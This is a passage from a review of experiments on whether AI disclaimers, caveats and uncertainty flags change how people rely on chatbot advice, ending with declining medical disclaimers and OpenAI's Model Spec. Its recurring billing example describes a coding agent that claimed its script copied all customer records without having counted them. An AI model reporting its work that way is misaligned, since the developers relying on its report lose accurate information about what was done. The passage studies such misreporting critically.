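Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice that ChatGPT itself displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three patient descriptions, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the student read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other one was correct, and could then switch. Only some students, chosen at random, saw a prominent notice with the advice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

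Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. With 15.3% as the baseline, that interval corresponds to rates from roughly 8% to 32%. The data are therefore compatible with the notice either halving or doubling how often students give way to the AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. It produced 558 decisions, and students changed their minds in only about 87 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 15% to 10%, an experiment needs about 680 independent decisions in each group. This trial had about 280 per group, and they were not fully independent because each student made three.

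The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with. Kıyak and colleagues measured "weight of advice", which is 0 when people ignore advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. The average was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research. The researchers infer that the students already found ChatGPT so unconvincing that a warning could hardly reduce its influence further.

The comparison with 0.30 is shaky, because weight of advice was designed for numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way. A student with two options can only switch or not, so one whose certainty dropped from 90% to 55% would count as having ignored the advice. But the main point doesn't depend on this comparison. Without any notice, students kept their diagnosis 85% of the time, so a notice that made them more cautious could have affected only the other 15%.

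Even a clear effect would have been hard to judge, because both diagnoses fitted each case. Switching was therefore not a mistake, and a student who followed the notice and checked would have found support for either answer. The experiment measured how far people deferred to ChatGPT, but not whether they could tell its good advice from its bad advice and act accordingly.

The notice may have had one effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those shown the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. If the notice had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the effect is real, the notice made some students think harder about advice they were going to reject anyway.

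Prior exposure is another problem for any experiment that uses this sentence. Most of the students, including those in the group without the notice, had probably seen it many times in ChatGPT. The result could mean either that the notice never worked or that it once worked but had lost its effect before the experiment began.

### Less trust in AI, but the same opinions

A longer warning can make people trust AI less without protecting them from a particular AI-written text. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" notice alongside a longer warning. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American adults read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting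 everyone. A control group read about the retirement of an invented radio host.

After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society". They also rated how much they trusted AI-generated information. The one-sided article shifted opinions, with no clear difference between a byline naming ChatGPT and one naming a human.

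One group saw ChatGPT's sentence after the article. It had no detectable effect on their opinions, and the data fitted "no effect" almost six times better than "an effect". The result for trust was less conclusive, because the data fitted "no effect" only about 1.6 times better, so the sentence may have lowered trust slightly.

Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes state falsehoods. This group trusted AI-generated information less, but the article influenced their opinions as much as it did everyone else's.

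A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The warning, now 301 words long, specifically mentioned these tricks. Trust fell again. Agreement with the article's position fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, but that drop could be due to chance. A 77-word correction after the article summarized the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. It reduced agreement by 0.36 standard deviations, a clear effect.

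The experiment doesn't establish that corrections work and warnings don't. The difference between the warning and correction groups was well within the range of chance, as Spearing and colleagues acknowledge. Readers who got both the warning and the correction did best, and their opinions were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers didn't know enough to find the article's flaws. In the review's terms, they became more skeptical but could not verify anything. Participants in a ten-minute paid survey also had little reason to check whether a professor existed.

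The opinion measure also has a weakness, because whether tax cuts benefit all of society is partly a political question, and readers may agree with an article's conclusion while doubting every statistic in it. Asking whether they believed the invented 30% increase in patents would have tested the effect on false statements more directly.

### A reminder inside the answer

Results are somewhat better for reminders that form part of the chatbot's answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people online and paid small bonuses for correct answers. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. They answered every question alone, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose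 at random whether the advice was good or bad.

For a quarter of the participants, every piece of advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". It went on to say that the chatbot might not know the full context. A control group got the same advice without the disclaimer. (The other two groups saw highlighted doubts or advice that left out the final answer.)

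The analysis covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as a ratio:

share of helpful advice that people followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice that they followed.

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. For the jars, the table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward the suggested number.

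| Task | Disclaimer | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | No | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic questions | Yes | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |

On the logic questions, people with the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and good advice slightly more often. The improvement in the ratio was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither of the other two designs produced a significant improvement. Only in the disclaimer group, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence from it than people who followed right advice. On the jars, people with the disclaimer seemed to follow both kinds of advice less, and the ratio barely changed.

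This disclaimer appeared under both good and bad advice, so it could have helped people tell them apart only by getting them to examine the advice. That would explain the difference between the tasks. Readers can check an answer to a logic question from the question itself, but they can't count the jellybeans in the middle of a jar. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a general caveat is worth heeding if checking takes little enough effort.

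The timing data don't support this explanation, though. People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, relative to their time on the question alone, so any closer examination of the advice added little time.

The improvement may also be luck. The researchers ran twelve tests of the disclaimer's effect on reliance and, following their published plan, did not correct for the number of tests. If a notice did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 46%. These tests overlap, so the true figure is lower. The only other result below 0.05 was on the jars, where people with the disclaimer were less likely to adopt unhelpful advice almost completely (21% did, compared with 32% of the control group; p = 0.02). But they also seemed less likely to adopt helpful advice, so this looks more like general caution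 than better judgment. The only evidence for better judgment is therefore the result on the logic questions, which is weak at p = 0.04. The groups also showed no clear difference in how many logic questions they finally got right.

The setting also favored a disclaimer, because half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong and doubting it was often justified. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same amount of doubt would make people reject many more correct answers for each error they avoided.

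### A misleading tutor in 2024

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports an earlier test of disclaimers on students who had marks at stake. In March and April 2024, the researchers gave a database class at a Canadian university access to a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 used the tutor. They answered the first question alone and could revise their answer after talking to the tutor. For about half of the students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a warning about its accuracy, but did not prescribe the wording.

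The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.1 of a mark, out of one, by revising their answers, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06).

*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which shares two researchers with this study, cites the result as showing that disclaimers reduced students' overreliance, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The tutor was also so misleading that anything that made students ignore it would have protected their marks. Students with disclaimers changed slightly fewer parts of their answers, 1.04 compared with 1.26, although this too could be chance. With a 2026 tutor that usually got such questions right, the same caution might have lowered their marks.

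The disclaimers may have changed how students used the tutor. Students who saw them wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully. But none of them mentioned the disclaimers in their written comments. Several students asked for citations or links to course material to make the answers easier to check. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", whereas disclaimers usually shift responsibility to the user.

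The two experiments with ChatGPT's stock sentence found no clear effect on decisions, while the two with a reminder inside the answer found a possible one. The reminders were less familiar and harder to separate from the advice, and they addressed the reader's own problem. But the tasks differed too. The logic and database questions had right answers, and the AI was often wrong about them. Nobody has compared the two kinds of caveat on the same task, so it's unclear how much the wording and position matter.

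### How strong the evidence is

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they reviewed, even though such warnings are among the easiest for an organization to add. They see more promise in cues that show people where an AI system tends to fail.

The review's description of the results is fair, but it rests on little evidence. Of the 18 studies in its summary table, only three tested a general notice: the ones with the medical students, the economics article and the logic questions. The review therefore doesn't independently confirm those experiments. According to the table, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two skepticism.

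The review also picks a poor example when it describes the experiment with logic questions and jars as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That experiment measured confidence and reliance rather than awareness of possible errors, and its most promising result was a change in behavior. The economics experiments are a better example, because the longer warnings lowered trust but did not clearly change opinions.

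### Nobody has measured whether the notice wears off

These experiments tested whether a notice has an effect, but they did not test whether the effect fades as people see the notice repeatedly. The medical students saw it with at most three cases, the readers of the economics article saw it once, and the people with the logic questions and jars saw it four times. The database students saw a disclaimer after every reply and could keep using the tutor for three more questions after the first, but the researchers compared their performance only on the first.

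Both papers on reminders inside the answer warn that the effect may fade. Bo and colleagues suggest working disclaimers into the conversation less predictably, or showing them only when errors are especially likely. They credit the first idea to the classroom experiment, but that experiment had no group with a fixed disclaimer and didn't track the effect over time. The second idea comes from research on alarm fatigue.

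Repeating a caveat within a study isn't enough to measure habituation. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) describes a survey in which 115 people judged 15 pieces of medical advice from a chatbot, seven of them with disclaimers. The order was not randomized, so any decline in people's response to the disclaimers couldn't be separated from the effects of differences between the cases.

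The field study in *Safety Nudges* is the closest thing to a long-run test. It followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks and tested specific flags instead of a blanket notice. A browser extension used a second AI model to check each answer and flag possible problems, such as invented facts or unjustified certainty. The researchers recorded the flags but hid them from users in the first week, then showed them in the second. In that second week, the extension flagged 44% of answers, or about 34 per person.

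Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool made them more aware of possible harms. Their behavior changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot in 8.7% of their next messages after a hidden flag and 10.8% after a visible one, a difference that could be due to chance. They may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the extension couldn't record.

The study didn't test whether people responded less to the flags as the second week went on. Its design might have hidden a decline anyway, because participants could earn up to $40 for rating the flags and so had a reason to keep looking at them. Ordinary users aren't paid to do this, and they use chatbots for much longer than a week.

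*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested repeated AI advice rather than a repeated notice. When people got feedback, their reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged over successive rounds. Without feedback, their reliance showed no systematic change. Feedback also matters for false-alarm learning, because readers can't learn that a caveat is usually unnecessary unless they find out that the answers were right. If chatbot users seldom find out, any fading of a notice's effect is more likely to come from habituation.

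A direct test of habituation would give several groups the same AI tool for a few weeks. One group would see a notice from the first day and another only in the final week, when both would encounter the same planted errors. If the second group caught more of the errors, the notice would have lost some of its effect on the first. A third group could see the notice from the first day but reworded in the final week, which would help distinguish habituation from the other explanations. The notice would have to be unlike those of existing chatbots, or people would already be used to it.

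Such a test also needs a notice that works at first, because otherwise there is no effect that could fade with repetition. It would also need many participants. Suppose each person sees one planted error, and a new notice raises the share of people who catch it from 30% to 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement requires about 350 people per group. If repetition then halves the improvement, so that only 35% catch the error, the same chance of detecting the decline requires nearly 1,500 per group. Few university researchers could follow that many people for weeks. An AI company could do so easily, but it couldn't plant errors in its customers' real work, so it would first have to find out which of its ordinary answers were wrong.

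## Experiments with caveats about particular statements

Unlike a blanket notice, a caveat on a specific answer can show readers which answers to check, if it appears mainly on wrong answers and readers respond to it. Readers do respond to how an answer expresses doubt. In a simulated trivia game described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but chance can't explain gaps this large. Getting models to express doubt mainly on wrong answers is harder than getting readers to respond to it.

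### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and researchers often treat this probability as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of that confidence people can pick up from the text. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored these estimates in two ways:

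- *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If someone gives a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of them are, the error for that group is 0.30. A perfect score is 0.
- *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

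| | Model's own confidence | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the default wording, people usually overestimated the accuracy of the answers and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's confidence closed about a third to two-thirds of the gap between people and the model in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

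No participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence, though. The researchers had the models write "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" versions of each explanation, showed participants a version regardless of the model's confidence, and later kept only the judgments where the two matched. They also chose the cutoffs between the three levels to give good scores on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 across all the cutoffs they tried, compared with 0.69 for the chosen ones. That is still better than the default wording, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the table shows.

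The questions also made the models' expressions of doubt unusually informative, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-4o got only 63% of the questions right, compared with 85% in the larger set they came from. A model that is confident about nearly everything would have less doubt to express.

Matched wording helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. When people rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They sometimes recognized a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A flag is more useful to someone who can look things up or run a test.

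Long explanations can weaken the effect of a flag. They made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were correct. In the billing example, a detailed and fluent report could therefore offset the doubt in its last line.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which people could look things up. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One group saw these answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems". The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

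| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI without flags | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 90% | 48% | 73% |

The first-person flag raised overall accuracy by nine percentage points. The improvement with the impersonal flag was smaller and could be due to chance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw the first-person flag did much worse than people who had no AI.

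Kim and colleagues placed these flags at random, so a flagged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. The flags still seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group were right 52% of the time if the answer had a flag and 44% if it didn't. Both figures are higher than the 33% among people who never saw a flag, although all of these estimates are imprecise. Participants also reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the flagged answers and 23% of the others.

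As in the test of reminders on logic questions, half of the AI's answers were wrong, which favored general caution. The first-person flags lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so a company might hesitate to add them even if they work.

Flags that appear only on errors can help much more. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system, working out of sight, picks one and places it. They showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt only to messages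 about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

Part of this improvement came from the descriptions, because a person who asked for a pink spiral can see the mistake when the AI reports placing a blue one. The flags were unrealistically accurate, since the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When the researchers instead placed flags according to the model's uncertainty, people deferred to the flags but didn't make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such flags can do more harm than good.

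More detailed flags don't necessarily help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with AI help. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw red shading on individual words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the scores for each step made them less likely to check outside sources. None of the designs reliably improved accuracy.

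One possible reason is that a flag on one word makes the rest of the answer look safe. If so, a developer who reads an agent's note that "I did not test empty addresses" may assume that the agent tested everything else. However, Villavicencio and colleagues estimated and displayed uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences.

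### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An answer can also give readers material for judging it themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

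| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement in both columns. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to its starting level.

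These sources were better than those an AI system might provide in practice. They were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted a wrong answer. An AI system that took a wrong answer from a bad website would probably link to that website.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source, while 45 clicked on one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The links may have helped less than this difference suggests, because careful people are more likely to click.

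Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing those figures gives about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of the others. The researchers did not add the contradictions on purpose, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

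A coding agent could make such contradictions easier to see. If it had been required to print the number of customer records in the old and new databases next to its claim that it copied all of them, the developer could have noticed the difference without relying on the agent's judgment about what was uncertain.

### Who checks

People differ greatly in how much they check, and this may limit what a flag can achieve. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was correct half the time. They could click a button to search the web for each question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on self-reports.

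Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. In the researchers' model, a person whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of consulting a non-AI website. People were also somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

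Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the questions, although they describe it as an attitude that people brought with them. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just checked the answers and found mistakes. Trust probably affects checking, but the experiment can't show how much of the relationship is due to checking's effect on trust.

A flag would add little for the 82 people who always checked, and it would have to overcome a habit in the 63 who never did. The experiment didn't include flags, so it can't show whether they would overcome that habit.

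Checking didn't always help, either. People who visited more non-AI websites were no more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, such as which investment firm had committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. None had, but a search turned up several near misses. People can therefore follow a flag to "check this" and still get the answer wrong. Web searches probably help more in ordinary use, where most questions are easier.

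The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", and the other half had a neutral one. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect with false health claims. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them misinformation, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers also gave some people a small warning icon, some a button they could press to check the claim, and some a button they had to press before continuing. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*,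 a Penn State University news article, reports that nearly half of the people with the optional button checked the claim. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button.

People who choose to press a button may already be more skeptical, so comparing them with people who don't press it could exaggerate the effect. The required button partly avoids this problem because users can't choose whether to press it. A more serious limit is that the assistant always gave false information, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who use the tool still trust true claims.

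### Whether models know when they are wrong

A company that wants to flag wrong answers needs discrimination, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to flag.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) gives the example of a model with a well-calibrated confidence score and an error rate of 25%. To lower the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers. The paper also cites results for a method that asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. The method's average discrimination score was 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

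The next table applies such scores to the earlier example of 1,000 statements with 50 errors. In that example, checking a flagged statement is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 8.3%. In each row, the system flags 10% of the right statements. The calculation assumes confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong statements.

| Discrimination | Errors flagged, out of 50 | Share of flagged statements that are wrong | Minutes saved by checking them |
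|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35 | 27% | 580 |
| 0.79 | 22 | 19% | 300 |
| 0.65 | 12 | 11% | 60 |
| 0.55 | 7 | 7% | −40 |

The original example assumed a flag roughly as good as the one in the first row. At a score of 0.79, the flags are still worth heeding, but they miss more than half of the errors. The last two rows use scores from the puzzle experiment. When Poelitz and colleagues asked a model how likely each piece was to be the right one, its answers had a discrimination score of 0.65. The uncertainty measure they used to place flags for human readers scored only about 0.55. With a score that low, readers in the example would lose time heeding the flags.

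In the puzzle experiment, the models expressed more uncertainty when the instructions were vague. But when the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and the models' uncertainty hardly changed. They didn't recognize that these pieces made the task harder. A coding agent that never considers empty address fields likewise has no reason to flag them. Models also often didn't say so when they were uncertain. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

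*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that the accuracy of stated confidence varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so few of its wrong answers stood out. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the standard version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

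Overconfidence can be much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. It resolved about 10%, which is impressive for open conjectures but far below its average estimate of 62%.

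The way the problems were selected explains some of this gap. A model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those where its estimates are too high, so it may be less overconfident about mathematics in general. But an agent makes a similar selection when it decides which claims to leave unflagged, and these will include the false claims it is most confident in.

More capable models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored how close their stated probabilities came to the outcomes. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always beat older ones, although larger models and more reasoning generally helped. Two models did better than the human tester. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), when newer models judge whether a text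 is faithful to its source, their verdicts fit their stated confidence better than those of older models, though a verdict can fit the model's confidence and still be wrong. A company that replaces its model should therefore test its flags again, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

### Many flags, and "not checked"

It's unknown whether specific flags lose their effect as people see more of them. In the medical experiment, people saw four flags in one session. Steyvers and colleagues showed each person about 13 "not sure" explanations but didn't report whether people responded less to the later ones. People may see far more flags in real products. In the two-week field study, for example, the browser extension flagged 44% of chatbot answers. Students in the phone experiment obeyed specific warnings less as the three weeks went on, so AI flags could well lose their effect too.

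To test this, researchers could give two groups an assistant whose flagged statements are wrong equally often, but show one group five flags a day and the other fifty. If the second group checked a smaller share of its flags after a few weeks, a difference in accuracy could not explain it, but a lack of time might. To rule that out, both groups should then spend a day with the same small number of flags.

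The experiments also used expressions of doubt, whereas the agent in the billing example wrote that it had not verified its work. Doubt concerns how likely a claim is to be true, while "I haven't checked" reports what the agent did. An agent can be 98% confident in a script it never ran, or run every available test and still have doubts. This difference could be useful because a tool can take "not checked" from the record of which tests the agent ran, so the flag would be accurate even if the model were badly overconfident.

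Readers may respond differently to the two phrases. "Not checked" gives the developer a task but no reason to think anything is wrong, so it may be easier to dismiss. Readers may also see it as an attempt to avoid blame. In the medical experiment, a few people interpreted even "I'm not sure" that way. Only five of the 186 people who saw flags said the AI wanted them to check the answer.

An experiment could give two groups of developers the same code changes, some with planted errors, and end an AI agent's report on each change with either "I'm not sure this works" or "I haven't tested this," depending on the group. The researchers would record how often developers ran a test and how often they approved a faulty change. If "I haven't tested this" led to more tests, agents should routinely report the checks they skipped. If it led developers to approve more faulty changes, agents would also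 need to say what could go wrong.

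## How AI caveats appear and fare in everyday use

Disclaimers that a chatbot is not a doctor were once fairly common, but by 2025 they had almost disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released since 2022. They drew the questions from common internet searches, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

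| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Most models had dropped the disclaimer earlier than these averages suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included one in 57.2% of its answers and accounts for most of the 2024 figure. The other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3%. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI's later models show the same decline, with rates of 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

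Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still gave a disclaimer for 69% of the chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. The unweighted average for the four models is about 10%. Disclaimers on images probably became rarer, but by less than they report.

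Chatbots may still give plenty of other caveats. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, and their definition would also have excluded doubt about a particular claim. A model could therefore have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "I'm not sure about this dose" and scored zero, although the second sentence is more useful. The researchers also used the models through the developer interface, which doesn't show the standing notice found in a consumer app.

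The old disclaimers were poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. With images, the models gave disclaimers more often when the picture showed signs of disease, so the disclaimers tracked how serious the condition was, which may have little to do with how likely the answer was to be wrong. Models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which is what we would expect if disclaimers reflected real doubt. But the correlation could also arise because newer models tend to be more accurate, and companies may have removed their disclaimers for other reasons.

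Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine those reasons because companies don't publish the details of how they train models to give disclaimers. In the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies want people to trust and use their products more. He adds that a company that leaves users to judge the answers frees itself of the obligation to give correct advice. If he is right, a company has a commercial reason to drop the caveat inside the answer and a legal reason to keep one somewhere on the screen, and a small standing notice satisfies both.

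Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting disclaimers is a much better idea than putting one in every answer. If every answer said that the model is not a doctor, the statement would become another blanket notice, and frequent users would soon know it by heart.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what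 the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Honesty therefore applies to an agent's reports on its own work as well as to its statements of uncertainty.

Under the Spec, a model should also state its assumption or ask if something is unclear or sensitive, or if an action would be expensive, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The question is informative because the user gets one only when there is a particular reason to worry. If the agent asked about every bill, the user would soon say yes out of habit.

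Another rule forbids the model to claim that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know whether it has. The rule is about a chatbot's memory of its users, but the same standard would have ruled out the billing agent's claim that its script had copied all customer records, because the agent had not counted them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a new section under which the model should make its actions legible and flag problems with human oversight. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The case of the changed bank details is similarly easy. The billing script is harder, because the agent left dozens of conditions untested and had to decide which to mention. A full list would have made the empty address field hard to notice among trivial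 items.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now follow what people prefer. A user who finds caveats tiresome can presumably ask for fewer, but the model still has to be honest about its uncertainty. It's unclear which caveats are a matter of style and which ones honesty requires. A developer who tells an agent to "stop adding disclaimers" after nineteen identical ones probably still wants to be told about a skipped test.

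But the company may benefit from keeping caveats that nobody reads. One goal of an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) was to protect the company "from legal and reputational harm".

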